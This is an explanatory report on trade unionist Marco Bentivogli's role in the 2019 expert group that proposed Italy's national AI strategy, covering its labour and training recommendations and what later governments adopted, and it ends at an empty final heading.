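# Marco Bentivogli and Italy's national artificial intelligence strategy

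## Who is Marco Bentivogli, and how did a union leader come to help draft an AI strategy?

Marco Bentivogli, born in 1970, is an Italian trade unionist. From 2014 to 2020 he led FIM-CISL, the metalworkers' federation of CISL, one of Italy's main union confederations. In the first half of 2019, he and 29 others chosen by the Ministry of Economic Development (Ministero dello Sviluppo Economico, or MISE) drafted proposals for Italy's first national strategy on artificial intelligence. Their 106-page text, dated July 2019, is MISE's *Proposte per una strategia italiana per l'intelligenza artificiale* (2019), or the 2019 Proposals for short.

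The expert group included the roboticist Giorgio Metta, the computer-vision researcher Rita Cucchiara, the constitutional lawyer Oreste Pollicino and the Franciscan theologian Paolo Benanti. Bentivogli had no comparable academic standing. His curriculum vitae, *Marco Bentivogli* (2022), lists a 1989 technical-school diploma in computing and a degree in economics and politics that he finished only in January 2020, months after the group's last meeting. He brought a long record of bargaining over factory jobs and some recent practice at writing industrial policy with a minister.

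### The 2016 contract and its right to training

"Metalworker" is a broad term in Italian labour relations. The sector's national agreement, Federmeccanica's *Contratto collettivo nazionale di lavoro per i lavoratori addetti all'industria metalmeccanica privata* (2016), covers steelworks, shipyards and car plants, but also firms that produce and maintain computer hardware and software. So some of the people Bentivogli bargained for already worked in the computer business.

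Bentivogli signed that contract for FIM-CISL on 26 November 2016. Maurizio Landini of Fiom and Rocco Palombella of Uilm signed for the two rival metalworkers' unions, and the employers' associations Federmeccanica and Assistal signed for the companies. The contract introduced a right to training for each worker, rather than leaving training to the employer's discretion.

Bollettino ADAPT's *Rinnovo metalmeccanica*, a summary from a school of labour studies, explains that every permanent employee gained 24 hours of training in each three-year period, starting on 1 January 2017. A company could meet the obligation by running its own project or joining a local or sector-wide one. Workers not included in either kind of project could still claim 24 hours for training courses, with the company covering two-thirds, up to 300 euros. Twenty-four hours in three years is about one working day a year,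 which is not much time to learn a new trade. The fallback matters more than the number of hours, because without it an employer could have denied workers the training by doing nothing.

The 2016 clause did not cover fixed-term workers. The unions and employers added them only in the renewal of February 2021, after Bentivogli had left office, and only for contracts of at least nine months, according to Bollettino ADAPT's *Diritto alla formazione e formazione continua* (2021). The same renewal gave workers until the end of 2021 to use training hours left over from 2017–2019, which suggests that a fair number had not received their training on time, though it doesn't show how many.

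In *L'inquadramento e la formazione continua nel contratto collettivo nazionale di lavoro*, the labour lawyer Lassandari (2024) also doubts the quality of the training. Under the 2021 rules, shadowing a colleague can count as training, and the company can act as the provider with no evident test of its competence. Lassandari thinks a reasonable short-term goal in many Italian firms would be just to convince managers that training matters.

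Bentivogli's reputation on the subject rests heavily on this clause. The Festival dell'Economia speaker biography *Marco Bentivogli* calls him the "father" of the right to training. Three unions and two employers' associations signed the clause, so the credit is at least shared. It was still his signature issue, and he raised it in everything he wrote on industrial policy over the next two years.

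### Industry 4.0 and the plan with Calenda

In September 2016 the Italian government presented its Industry 4.0 plan, a package of incentives for firms to buy digitally connected machinery. Carlo Calenda, then Minister of Economic Development, wrote the plan. In *Italy: An unholy alliance*, a critique from the left, Garbellini and Gaddi calculate that a company that spent 1 million euros on qualifying equipment gained a tax benefit of 360,000 euros over five years, compared with 96,000 otherwise.

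The Festival dell'Economia credits Bentivogli with helping to build the plan. It is hard to say how much he contributed, and his curriculum vitae has no entry for it. He certainly took part in the debate about what the plan lacked. The criticism was that the state was subsidising machines but had done much less for the people who would work with them. In Bollettino ADAPT's *Il grande assente del piano Industry 4.0*, whose title calls labour the plan's "great absentee", Bentivogli pointed to the metalworkers' right to training and called Italian workers' skills gap "gigantic".

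He and Calenda took up that gap on 12 January 2018 in a long article for the business daily *Il Sole 24 Ore*. *Un piano industriale per l'Italia delle competenze* (Calenda and Bentivogli, 2018) set out a programme organised around skills, enterprise and work. It started from figures showing that only 29% of the Italian workforce had high digital skills, against an EU average of 37%, and that 8.3% of workers took part in training, against 10.8% in the EU, 18.8% in France and 29.6% in Sweden.

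Their main proposal was to extend the right to training in the metalworkers' clause to every employment relationship and include it as a specific item in the contract. They also asked for 400 million euros more a year for the higher technical institutes, which train technicians after secondary school. The institutes had about 9,000 students, and the two men wanted at least 100,000 by 2020. They proposed a permanent tax credit for training in digital production and a fund to help retrain workers displaced by technology or globalisation. The article is about the digital factory and whether Italian workers would be able to keep jobs in it, and it never mentions artificial intelligence.

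The joint byline drew nearly as much attention as the proposals. In *Dammi tre parole e ti ricostruisco l'Italia*, published in Il diario del lavoro, the journalist Nunzia Penelope noted that a minister and a union leader normally sit across the table from each other at MISE, where government and unions try to settle Italy's industrial crises. She described both men as something like Martians in their own camps, with Calenda a minister whom factory workers liked and Bentivogli an outsider within CISL with ambitions beyond the metalworkers.

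Garbellini and Gaddi were much more critical. They argued that no minister and union secretary in the history of the Republic had ever written a political programme together, and this one came out less than two months before a general election. A union has to guard its independence from governments, but Bentivogli had publicly allied himself with Calenda while dealing with his ministry over the Ilva steelworks and other disputes.

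That objection is serious, though their reading of the plan's contents is less fair. They thought it treated workers' rights as rigidities for companies to overcome, and the passages on moving wage bargaining closer to the individual firm can be read that way. But the plan also called for a universal right to training and a legal minimum wage in sectors without collective bargaining, neither of which obviously favors employers.

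In August 2018 Bentivogli and the technologist Massimo Chiriatti launched a manifesto for blockchain, a technique for keeping a shared ledger across many computers with no central owner. They wanted to extend its use to sustainability, work and new models of production, according to *Marco Bentivogli*, a biography from the literary festival Taobuk. The manifesto also appeared in *Il Sole 24 Ore*. A month later MISE sought experts on both blockchain and AI.

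### The call for experts

By then Luigi Di Maio, the leader of the Five Star Movement, had replaced Calenda as Minister of Economic Development. The election of March 2018 had brought in a coalition of Five Star and the League, and the centre-left, to which Calenda belonged, was now in opposition. Having written a programme with Calenda is unlikely to have helped Bentivogli at Di Maio's ministry, but it evidently didn't exclude him.

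The pressure for a strategy came partly from Brussels. In April 2018 the EU's member states signed a declaration of cooperation on AI, and on 7 December the European Commission launched a coordinated plan that invited each of them to adopt a national strategy by mid-2019, including investment levels and implementation measures. MISE had opened its call for experts in September, before the Commission's request was final, so the European plan explains the group's timetable better than the decision to create it. MISE's announcement of the call, *The Ministry sets up a Group of experts*, cited the approach then taking shape in the EU and a G20 ministerial declaration that Italy had joined.

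Applications were open until midnight on 15 October 2018. The ministry wanted up to 30 members, in three blocks of ten:

- ten for companies working in AI;
- ten for research centres, universities and think tanks, to which Pellicanò (2019), in *Ministry of Economic Development sets up two groups of experts*, adds public administrations;
- ten for the labour market, the professions, charities and other non-profit bodies, consumers and civil society in general.

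Bentivogli probably got his seat through the third block, since it is hard to see where else a serving union leader would have fitted. This is an inference, because MISE printed the final list of members in the 2019 Proposals without affiliations or blocks. No record gives the ministry's reasons for choosing him in particular.

Part of the group's brief also suited a union leader. Most of the brief concerned research, investment, talent, data and the legal framework, but the last item was an analysis of the effects of widespread AI on society and the economy, along with tools to soften the harm. Bentivogli had spent years negotiating over plant closures and could claim to know something about that. Judging by the manifesto, he could equally have joined the parallel group on blockchain, which had the same three blocks and, as Pellicanò reports, first met on the same day.

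### Six meetings and five subgroups

That day was 21 January 2019, which helps resolve a small disagreement among sources about when he joined. Bentivogli's curriculum vitae lists his membership from 2018. 5G Italy's *Marco Bentivogli*, a conference biography, and Taobuk both give January 2019, while Festival dell'Economia gives 2019 to 2021.

The first two versions are compatible. The Italian government wrote in its later consultation draft of the strategy that MISE set up the group at the end of 2018 and that the experts prepared their proposals between January and June 2019. So the experts were appointed in 2018 and started work in January 2019. There is less evidence for the end date of 2021. The ministry expected the group to finish within six months, and the 2019 Proposals record no meeting after May 2019. Perhaps nobody formally closed the mandate.

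The ministry's first timetable listed five meetings, the last on 25 March, but the group met six times and continued into May. Between meetings the members worked in subgroups. MISE lists five of these in the final text: ethics and regulation, research and technological development, the data economy, training and skills, and public administration.

No record assigns any member to a subgroup, though training and skills would be the natural one for Bentivogli. The record of that subgroup is itself a little unclear. The fifth draft of MISE's *Proposte per una Strategia Italiana per l'Intelligenza Artificiale* (2019), dated 10 May 2019, lists only four subgroups in its introduction and leaves out training and skills. The draft already has sections on education, skills and work, so somebody was writing about them. Either the subgroup took shape late or the drafters forgot to list it.

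Under the call, the minister or a delegate was to chair the group. In practice, Andrea Cioffi, a senator and under-secretary at MISE, coordinated it. Mattia Corbetta, a ministry official, is credited with technical coordination and revision of the content. Outside contributions came from the Agency for Digital Italy, the government's Digital Transformation Team and Consob, the financial markets regulator.

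This does not quite fit the introduction to the 2019 Proposals, which describes the text as exclusively the work of independent experts and adds that it does not bind the Italian government. The members' own role is similarly awkward, because the ministry had recruited them as representatives of business, research and society but they signed as independent experts. The difference matters for a union secretary. As a representative, Bentivogli would have answered to FIM-CISL for what the text said about jobs, whereas as an expert he answered only for his own judgement, and it was hard to hold him even to that because the document was collective and attributed nothing to individual members.

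The disclaimer also protected the government, because Di Maio's party could take credit for the strategy without committing to its proposals. Il Blog di Beppe Grillo, the site of the Five Star Movement's founder, presented the strategy as another important piece that the government had put in place.

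## What did the group propose on work, skills and industry?

The text welcomed on Grillo's blog contains 82 recommendations, but only five, R16 to R20, are mainly about the position of workers. The corresponding section, 4.4, fills less than two of the 106 pages that MISE published, compared with about seven for education and skills and about eight for public administration.

In R3, the expert group asked for AI that complements human intelligence rather than replacing it, and for policies that treat people as workers as well as citizens and consumers. The group described starting from the future of work, human relations and the environment as a "Copernican revolution", because strategies of this kind traditionally start from industrial competitiveness.

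### Work

The group made no forecast of how many jobs AI would destroy. It thought the quality of jobs mattered even more than the number, and believed quality was already falling. Companies were using algorithms to decide whom to hire and to monitor workers' performance. The group warned that this often led to discrimination, ever stricter rules and even the loss of workers' right to rest.

Its account of stress is more interesting because it gives employers a reason to care. When machines take over the repetitive parts of a job, people keep the harder parts. Workers on insecure contracts then face more demanding tasks with less certainty about their future. Some stay away from work, and others turn up when they aren't fit for it ("presenteeism"). Both reduce productivity.

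Platform work also raised a legal problem. A courier who signs a commercial contract with a platform lacks the guarantees of an employment contract, may be personally liable where an employer otherwise would be, and often has no union to turn to.

In R16, its main proposal, the group asked the government to introduce a right to training for all workers, whether or not they had a job. Special courses would help people in declining sectors move into growing ones. The same approach would apply to people on *cassa integrazione*, the fund that supports workers whose companies have suspended them, and to recipients of the citizens' income, the minimum-income benefit that the Five Star Movement had championed. The group did not specify how many hours of training people would receive or who would pay for it.

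The personal learning account in R17 was a portable record that workers could use to show employers what they had learned on the job or in courses. The group did not say it would hold any money. Under R18, professional intermediaries would guide people out of obsolete occupations and towards skills the country would need. The group gave the example of moving from repetitive manual work to coding, which it said was already happening in the United States, but it named no scheme and gave no results.

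In R19, the group asked the government to create the conditions for precarious and self-employed workers to have collective representation, either through ordinary unions or through "social digilogue", its term for talks between employers and workers that also cover online work. In R20, it asked for close monitoring of how automation affects workers' health and wellbeing, but did not say who would do it or what should happen if the results were bad.

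None of the five proposals would regulate algorithmic hiring or monitoring, although this was the sharpest part of the group's diagnosis. Elsewhere, the group wanted consumers to have a right to object to automated decisions and an easy way to contest them, but it did not include the same right in its labour proposals. It also did not ask companies to negotiate with unions before installing such systems, which is odd because a union secretary signed the document.

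The group's industrial proposals are also in tension with its chapter on risk. There, citing the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, the group warned that firms may replace workers with AI that does the job no better, just to cut costs and avoid the complications of employing people. If that is right, the market by itself won't produce AI that complements workers. Yet R50 would make replacing workers cheaper, because it would prolong the extra tax depreciation for companies that buy digital machinery without requiring that the machinery help workers rather than replace them.

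In R61, the group suggested training various categories of workers, including people on the citizens' income, to label data and offering them this work as an option. AI systems of the time learned largely from data that people had labelled by hand, and Italy's public databases needed a lot of labelling. Recipients of the citizens' income already had to spend eight hours a week on projects useful to the community. The group saw the labelling work as an introduction to a new profession, but the work is repetitive, and the group itself said that machines take over repetitive tasks.

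### Skills

The group argued that Italy needed to train adults. Citing the OECD, it wrote that Italy had the largest number of adults with low basic skills of any Western country and ranked among the highest for jobs at risk of automation. It also argued that what people learned at school could not keep them in good jobs throughout their working lives, which averaged almost 32 years in Italy.

The proposals start with schools, where the group found digital courses poor or missing. R11 covers better-trained teachers, specialists to teach coding, and a revised curriculum that would also favour creativity and general culture. R12 would add a national AI competition for students aged 16 to 23, modelled on an existing one in cybersecurity.

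In R13, the group asked for a course in applied AI in every curriculum at the higher technical institutes, which Calenda and Bentivogli had wanted to expand. Students would learn to use existing tools, interpret the results and weigh the costs against the benefits, but would not study the mathematics or inner workings of AI methods. That seems sensible for technicians, though someone who doesn't know how a system works may find it hard to notice when it is wrong. The group set no target for the number of students.

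R14 would include AI throughout master's degrees in computer science and computer engineering, and possibly in the last year of the bachelor's degree. Law or literature students would get a lighter version, a sort of "conversion to AI" that taught them what the tools could do in their own field.

The group was bluntest about managers. In R15 it called Italy's industrial leadership "old" and culturally little inclined to renewal, and said it had to understand the technology before it could lead anyone else through the change. As evidence, the group cited the fact that only 12% of Italian companies had started an AI project. It proposed a fairly mild remedy, an information campaign with local meetings where experts would explain to owners of small and medium-sized firms what AI could do for them. Austria had organised nine such events. The group wanted the meetings to stress retraining for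 the whole workforce, but it named five business associations and the publicly backed competence centres as hosts and did not mention the unions.

### The bet on embedded AI

The group began its industrial strategy by acknowledging that Italy was behind in digital industry and AI. By the group's figures, these made up 1.2% of Italian GDP, against 1.7% in Europe, 2.2% in China and 3.3% in the United States. Italy could not outspend the American and Chinese companies that dominated the field, so the group looked for a part of the field where size mattered less.

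The group chose embedded AI, which R5 makes the focus of the whole strategy. Embedded AI runs in the machine itself or close by, so the machine doesn't have to send its data to a distant data centre, as it usually would. A sensor on a production line can then detect early signs of a fault and call for maintenance before the line stops, without waiting for a response from the data centre. Processing the data locally also saves energy.

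The group had three reasons to think it suited Italy:

- Italy was already good at the physical side. It was Europe's second manufacturing country after Germany and also second to Germany in robots installed in 2017. By citations, its robotics research ranked second in the world, behind the United States, while its AI research ranked only seventh.
- Factory data would stay in the factory. A supplier that collects data from its customers' machines can learn how the best of them work, and may build that knowledge into new models that it sells to their competitors. Many small Italian firms live off exactly this kind of know-how.
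- Good industrial AI needs people who understand the industry, because somebody has to label the data correctly. The group thought this would make the market harder for the international giants to attack.

The third reason is the most doubtful. Specialist knowledge protects a firm only as long as its rivals can't buy it or learn it from data. Embedding AI also changes where a system runs more than where it is trained. The group noted that training deep neural networks takes enormous computing power, and it wanted a supercomputer for this, so the dependence on large machines would remain.

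The idea grew more prominent as the group worked. FIRSTonline's *Artificial Intelligence*, a news summary of the 10 May draft, quotes passages on processing data near the machines that generate it and on preserving companies' know-how. But the contents page of MISE's May draft lists no section on embedded AI. By July the subject had its own section and R5.

The group was less selective about sectors. It argued that Italy should concentrate its money because scattered investments would be too small to make a difference, but R39 lists a wide range of priorities: manufacturing, robotics and connected devices; services, above all health and finance; transport, food and energy; public administration; and culture. These seem to cover every large part of the Italian economy except construction and perhaps retail.

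In R22, the group proposed an "AI Jobs law" to bring experts into industry. Companies would receive subsidies or tax relief for hiring people with doctorates in fields important to AI, provided the jobs were properly paid and the contracts lasted at least three years. Companies could also get help to train their existing staff. The group worried that Italy trained researchers to a very high level and then lost them to other countries.

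### I3A and the missing total

The largest project was I3A, the Italian Institute for Artificial Intelligence, proposed in R38. The group modelled it on Germany's Max Planck and Fraunhofer institutes and Israel's Weizmann Institute. I3A would do applied research, up to demonstrating a technology in realistic conditions. A separate company, funded mostly with private money, would help businesses turn the results into products. I3A's first research plan would focus on algorithms for embedded AI.

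The group wanted the institute to have about 1,000 people, with 600 at a central hub and about 35 at each of ten centres linked to universities or other institutes. From the fifth year it would need about 80 million euros a year, or some 80,000 euros each. The sum per person isn't lavish for a place meant to attract first-class researchers from abroad, but the total was close to the 85 million euros spent on developing AI algorithms in all of Italy in 2018.

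I3A would also have to win outside funding worth 30% of the state's contribution. This would add 24 million euros a year and bring the staff to 1,300, so the cost per person would stay the same.

| Item | Cost given by the group |
|---|---|
| I3A, from year five | about 80 million euros a year |
| Technology-transfer company, first five years | 20–30 million euros in total |
| Technology-transfer company, at full operation | a contribution of about 5–10 million euros |
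| Doubling Italy's computing capacity | about 35 million euros |

Italy had about 50 petaflops of supercomputing capacity (a petaflop is a million billion calculations a second), and a five-petaflop machine cost about 3.5 million euros. In section 8.5 the group raised the aim to tripling capacity within five years. At that price, the extra 100 petaflops would cost about 70 million euros. The group added that Italy would have to multiply its capacity by at least five to seven to match Britain or Japan.

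In section 8.5, the group explains how it estimated costs but gives no total. For the bodies that would coordinate the strategy, it used the costs of Acatech, Germany's academy of engineering. It assumed that the state would pay 30% of the technology-transfer company. It also counted the technology competitions that I3A would run and contributions to new university posts in applied AI. According to R79, the group gave its spending estimate to the ministry, but readers are told only that the expected benefits amply justified it. There is also no figure for I3A's first four years.

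The omissions from the group's cost estimate matter more for labour. The group acknowledged that its recommendations would cost more than the estimate, which excluded training and communication, the new system for managing data, other research funding and investment in infrastructure. The Proposals gave a rough cost for a research institute but none for a right to training for every adult in the workforce, so the institute was much easier to put in a budget.

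### Risk

The group wanted to dispel "alarmism" and apocalyptic scenarios in which machines take over from humans and dominate the planet. A footnote excludes artificial general intelligence from the analysis because it is beyond the reach of current technology.

The reason given in the footnote is odd, because the group treats autonomous consciousness as a characteristic of artificial general intelligence, whereas most definitions concern the range of tasks a system can perform. A machine without consciousness could still do most people's jobs. Tying the two together let the group set aside the case that would have mattered most to its labour chapter, since complementarity assumes that people will keep some advantage over machines. The group supported that assumption with a table adapted from Patel and colleagues (2017), which lists judgement, dexterity and ease of learning as human strengths.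 The table also lists being hard to sterilise as a human weakness, so it seems to come from surgery, which is a narrow base for a view of the labour market.

The May draft has the same passage on alarmism but not the footnote. Between May and July, someone evidently felt the group should say what it was leaving out.

The group took nearer risks seriously. It separated malicious uses, such as cyberattacks and disinformation, from unintended harm. Its main example of unintended harm was an American system that learned from biased criminal records and therefore denied parole more readily to Black prisoners. It also worried that pilots and doctors were losing skills by relying on machines. It used the phrase "existential risk" for mass surveillance and for the environmental emergency, which many people see as one.

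The remedies were mostly legal. Under R29, everyone in the supply chain would assess an AI system's risks in proportion to the risk they created, and a strict precautionary principle would apply where nobody could quantify the danger. In R32, the group suggested compulsory insurance, as for cars, with a national fund for uninsured cases. The group thought Italy's civil code could already deal with liability, through its article on dangerous activities or perhaps the one on animals, which makes whoever is using an animal responsible for the damage it does.

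### Can any of this be traced to Bentivogli?

No record shows who drafted section 4.4, so the text is the only evidence of who wrote it. The most obvious possible link to Bentivogli is in R16, which uses the same expression, "right to training", as the metalworkers' contract he signed in 2016. In both, the right belongs to the individual.

R16 differs greatly from the contract, though. The contract gave employees in one sector a right to training from their employer. R16 also covers the unemployed, who have no employer, so the state would have to take on at least part of the duty. The article Bentivogli wrote with Calenda is a closer match, because it proposed extending the right beyond the metalworkers and its other ideas on training have some counterpart in the Proposals. It also called for a legal minimum wage, which the Proposals do not include, even though the group complained in R19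 that platform workers earned too little.

This makes it plausible that Bentivogli argued for R16, or at least was glad to sign it, but doesn't show that he wrote it. Lifelong training was a standard recommendation by 2019, and the group drew on the OECD's work on the subject. Any of the members recruited from the labour market and civil society could have proposed it.

If anything, the other labour recommendations seem to have come from someone other than Bentivogli. The Italian text uses the English terms "personal learning account" and "social digilogue", which suggests that the drafters took them from an international report rather than from Italian bargaining. The most likely source is the EU's expert group on digital change and labour markets. R20 credits that group, and the bibliography includes its 2019 final report, by Maarten Goos and colleagues. The bibliography also lists three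 works by Andrea Renda, another member of the Italian group, but none by Bentivogli.

Comparing the drafts doesn't settle the matter either. The labour section had the same title in MISE's May draft as in July and was about as long, so the group had decided to treat work separately by 10 May at the latest. A change elsewhere concerns blockchain, the subject of Bentivogli's 2018 manifesto. In May the group wrote that the spread of blockchain and similar technologies would make AI even more important. In July it wrote only that, according to some experts, this might happen, especially if the technology overcame its problems with cost and scale. Bentivogli may have agreed with the change, or he may have been overruled.

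## Which of these proposals did Italian governments adopt?

By the end of 2025, Italian governments had included five of the group's six main proposals on work, hiring and research in at least one official text: the right to training, the personal learning account, monitoring of automation's effects on workers, subsidised hiring of AI experts, and I3A. Most of these did not last long. The sixth proposal, collective representation for precarious workers, did not appear in any official text.

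The government moved quickly at first. The Ministero dello Sviluppo Economico's draft for public consultation, *Strategia Nazionale per l'Intelligenza Artificiale* (2019), is dated 31 July 2019, the same month as the 2019 Proposals. The coalition of Five Star and the League collapsed in August. The next government, of Five Star and the centre-left, did not publish the group's final text until 2 July 2020, and it published its own *Strategia Nazionale per l'Intelligenza Artificiale* (2020) that September.

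Mario Draghi's government started over with a new strategy, the *Programma strategico Intelligenza Artificiale 2022-2024* (2021). Giorgia Meloni's government followed with the *Strategia italiana per l'intelligenza artificiale 2024-2026* from the Agency for Digital Italy (AGID), and then the national AI law, Law 132/2025 (*Legge 23 settembre 2025, n. 132*).

| Proposal | Draft, July 2019 | Strategy, September 2020 | Programme, 2022–2024 | Strategy, 2024–2026 |
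|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right to training | Support for companies that train staff | Adopted in name, as tax relief or vouchers | Dropped | Courses, but no right |
| Personal learning account | Adopted | Dropped | Absent | Absent |
| Representation of precarious workers | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Monitoring effects on workers | Only the strategy's general impact | Labour-market observatory | Dropped | Absent |
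| Subsidised hiring of AI experts | Adopted in outline | Adopted for PhDs | Widened to science and technology graduates | Adopted for AI researchers |
| I3A | An unnamed "central node" | Adopted | Replaced by a research network | Split among several bodies |

### From a right to a voucher

In the 2019 draft, the government promised to help companies train their workers to do their existing jobs better or to move to new ones. This left the decision with the employer, which the metalworkers' clause and R16 were meant to prevent.

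The government's view of the labour market may explain the change. The Ministero dello Sviluppo Economico cited a Politecnico di Milano forecast that automation might replace 3.6 million Italian jobs within 15 years, while a shrinking workforce and rising demand would leave 4.7 million unfilled. Italy would therefore still be about 1.1 million workers short. On those figures, AI looks more like a way to ease a labour shortage than a threat to workers. Some individuals could still lose out, since a clerk who loses a job at 55 can't necessarily become a nurse.

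The right returned, at least as a heading, in the September 2020 *Strategia Nazionale per l'Intelligenza Artificiale*, where measure 4.8 is called "introduction of the right to continuing training". Under it the government offered tax relief or vouchers for courses from providers with proven AI skills, including courses for people moving into growing sectors. The measure did not set a number of hours or say who could claim them, and from whom. A voucher that any worker could demand would come fairly close to R16, but tax relief usually goes to whoever pays for the course, often the employer. The government set a more exact goal for public employees, as it wanted AI courses to reach at least half of them within three years.

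Draghi's government dropped even the heading. Its programme quoted a World Economic Forum estimate that 85 million jobs might disappear by 2025 while 97 million new ones emerged, but none of its five measures on talent and skills was aimed at ordinary workers already in a job. They covered doctorates, young researchers, doctorates designed for the public administration, science teaching in schools, and AI courses at the higher technical institutes. Italy's plan for spending EU recovery funds did include 4.4 billion euros for GOL, a programme that helps unemployed people retrain and find work, but GOL belonged to the labour ministry and was not part of the AI programme.

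The strategy for 2024 to 2026 again included adult training. AGID wrote that no worker could be left behind and proposed separate courses for people who use AI, for managers and for technicians, with extra attention to older workers. Its most practical idea was the "supply-chain academy", in which training bodies, business associations and larger companies would jointly teach their own staff and those of their small suppliers. Small firms can rarely run such courses alone. But unions have no stated role, and workers whose employers do not take part have no right to the training. AGID also wrote that each action in the strategy had a numerical target, but the entry for this one gives none.

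The personal learning account lasted a much shorter time. In the 2019 draft, the government promised a transferable "work passport" and kept the group's English name for it in brackets. It also promised to fund job centres so that they could employ the intermediaries described in R18. Both ideas were gone by September 2020, leaving only a plan for online university courses whose credits people could add to their CVs.

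Under the later strategy, AGID wanted local "facilitators" to certify digital and AI skills within companies. This form of certification may help a company win customers or funding, but the account was meant to help workers who leave.

### The observatory and the duty to inform

In R20, the group had asked for close monitoring of how automation affects workers' health and wellbeing. The 2019 draft included an interministerial body to assess the strategy's economic and social impact, with no particular attention to workers. It also included incentives for AI that would detect workers' state of health, control access to forbidden areas and check that people wore their protective equipment. Such systems may well prevent accidents, but they monitor workers rather than the effects of automation on them.

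The September 2020 strategy came closer. It included an observatory on AI and the labour market that would publish an annual report and make recommendations, but the observatory disappeared in 2021. In 2024, AGID listed the effect on work among the strategy's risks and promised to protect the quality of jobs after companies adopted AI. However, none of its indicators for monitoring the strategy would show whether jobs had become better or worse. They include degree courses with AI content, doctoral students, public awareness, adoption by small firms and the number of start-ups.

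Article 12 of Law 132/2025 finally set up the observatory at the labour ministry, with the minister as chair. It has to draw up a strategy for AI at work, monitor AI's effect on the labour market, identify the sectors most affected and promote training for workers and employers. It must do this at no additional cost to the public finances, so a large programme of original research is unlikely. Its brief is closer to the 2020 version than to R20, because it concerns the labour market more than workers' health.

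Article 11 deals with a problem that the group had described but left out of its labour proposals. It requires employers to tell workers when they use AI, in the cases and in the manner set out in Article 1-bis of a 1997 decree on information about employment conditions. That article covers fully automated systems that make decisions or monitor people in hiring, assigning tasks, evaluating performance or ending a contract. The employer has to explain:

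- which aspects of the job the system affects, and for what purpose;
- how it works, what kinds of data it uses and its main parameters;
- what human checks exist, how accurate the system is and whether it might discriminate.

The employer must give the same information to the company's union representatives or, where there are none, to the local branches of the main unions. This helps workers who would otherwise not know why a shift or a promotion went to someone else. But employers do not have to reach an agreement with the unions. On a strict reading, the words "fully automated" also exclude systems that rank job applicants but leave the final choice to a manager, which is probably how many companies would use them.

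The government introduced this duty through Article 1-bis, added in a 2022 decree implementing an EU directive on transparent working conditions, so the expert group should not be credited with it. The EU's AI Act separately requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system in the workplace. Article 3 of Law 132/2025 states that the law creates no obligations for AI systems and general-purpose models beyond those in the AI Act, so the government was not trying to go much further than the EU. The labour ministry's December 2025 guidelines on AI at work are non-binding advice for employers.

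Italian governments did least about representation for precarious and self-employed workers. In 2019 the government intended to consult unions and employers about digital education in schools, not about representing these workers. In 2020 it proposed a permanent forum on AI, with members serving two-year terms, where "the different components of society" could speak to policymakers. A union might have obtained a seat, but that would not have helped a courier negotiate with a platform. The EU's 2024 directive on platform work has since addressed part of the problem. It gave member states until 2 December 2026 to introduce rules that make it easier for platform workers to be recognised as employees and to contact one another and their representatives.

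### Hiring experts

Subsidised hiring is the only one of the six proposals that appears in some form in all four strategy texts. In 2019, the government promised incentives for companies to hire specialists and PhDs trained in Italy. The 2020 version was the closest to the group's "AI Jobs law". Companies would have to pay PhDs adequately and would receive a larger incentive for offering more stable contracts. This was more flexible than the group's three-year minimum.

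In its 2021 programme, the Italian government suggested a tax credit or voucher for hiring people with science and technology backgrounds, a much larger group than AI experts. The subsidy was no longer tied to a stable contract. The government also wanted guidelines to bring AI experts' salaries into line with international levels.

By 2024, the reason for the subsidy had changed. Recovery money had paid for many new AI researchers on fixed-term contracts. AGID shared the group's earlier worry about losing researchers, and warned that ordinary funding probably couldn't keep the new ones once the recovery money ran out. It therefore proposed an extraordinary hiring plan for universities and research bodies, and incentives for companies to take on researchers trained with that money.

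### From I3A to AI4I

The government was cautious about I3A at first. In the 2019 draft it preferred a network of existing research centres, coordinated by a central node with its own physical site. In September 2020 it backed the full institute, kept the group's name for it and chose Turin as its home. I3A would have a hub with central laboratories and seven specialised centres, rather than the ten the group had wanted. The centres would be organised around the strategy's seven priority sectors, such as manufacturing, food and health, instead of embedded AI. The government wanted I3A to be one of Europe's leading institutes but gave no figure for its staff or budget.

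Draghi's government did not mention I3A in its programme. It proposed using the recovery plan to fund a "hub and spoke" network of existing centres. The plan included 1.61 billion euros for at least ten large research partnerships, one of them on AI. Split equally, that would be 161 million euros each for ten partnerships, or 107 million each for fifteen. This was a lot of money for Italian AI research, but the fund was temporary, whereas I3A was meant to have permanent funding.

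The AI partnership became FAIR, a foundation that works on the fundamentals of AI and, by AGID's count, involves more than 350 researchers in ten spokes. Turin did not have a working institute until 2024. That institute is a separate foundation for industrial applications, which AGID calls AI4Industry and which is now called AI4I. AGID wanted another foundation, under the prime minister's office, to carry out the whole strategy and keep a national register of datasets and models.

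AI4I receives about 20 million euros a year from the state, a quarter of the 80 million planned for I3A. At the same cost per person, that would support about 250 people instead of 1,000. AI4I keeps I3A's emphasis on applied research that companies can use, so it is partly a descendant of that proposal. But it is much smaller and operates alongside FAIR, while the group had wanted a single institute large enough to attract international attention.

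The 2019 draft strategy included about 1 billion euros of public money by 2025, which was supposed to attract an equal amount from private investors. The 2020 strategy raised the public share to 2.5 billion for 2021 to 2025, in anticipation of money from the EU recovery fund. The 2021 programme has no total. Its table comparing public investment in AI lists 5 billion euros for Germany and 3 billion for France, but Italy's entry is "result of the programme".

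The programme lists a "possible source of investment" for most of its measures on skills and research. Many of these are general funds, for which AI projects would have to compete with other projects. In 2024, AGID asked for a dedicated fund but did not say how large it should be, and it decided to monitor the strategy's results without considering their cost. Law 132/2025 allows up to 1 billion euros of public investment in companies working on AI, cybersecurity and related technologies, but none of it is set aside for training workers.

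### Inheritance or coincidence?

The group's influence is clearest up to September 2020. According to a closing note in the 2020 strategy, the document is based on the group's work. The government adopted both the national AI competition and the compulsory insurance, including its national fund, and ministry officials are unlikely to have thought of both independently.

After that, the connection is much looser. AGID wrote in 2024 that the group's proposals had gone into the 2021 programme, but its history omitted the September 2020 strategy. Its account fits some proposals, such as AI courses at the higher technical institutes, which survived every change of government, but not the labour proposals, most of which had disappeared by 2021. Where later measures do resemble the group's, European rules and money are often enough to explain the resemblance. A government with recovery funds for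 doctorates and research networks would probably have proposed them without the group.

The choice of drafters may also have mattered. Nine people wrote the 2021 programme, and Bentivogli was not among them. Three of the nine, Barbara Caputo, Rita Cucchiara and Michela Milano, had sat on the 2019 group, and all three are academic AI researchers. The programme came from the ministries for universities and research, economic development, and technological innovation, without the labour ministry. No record shows that anyone decided to remove the labour proposals, and it may be that nobody involved was responsible for defending them.

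## What has Bentivogli said about AI policy, and how was it received?

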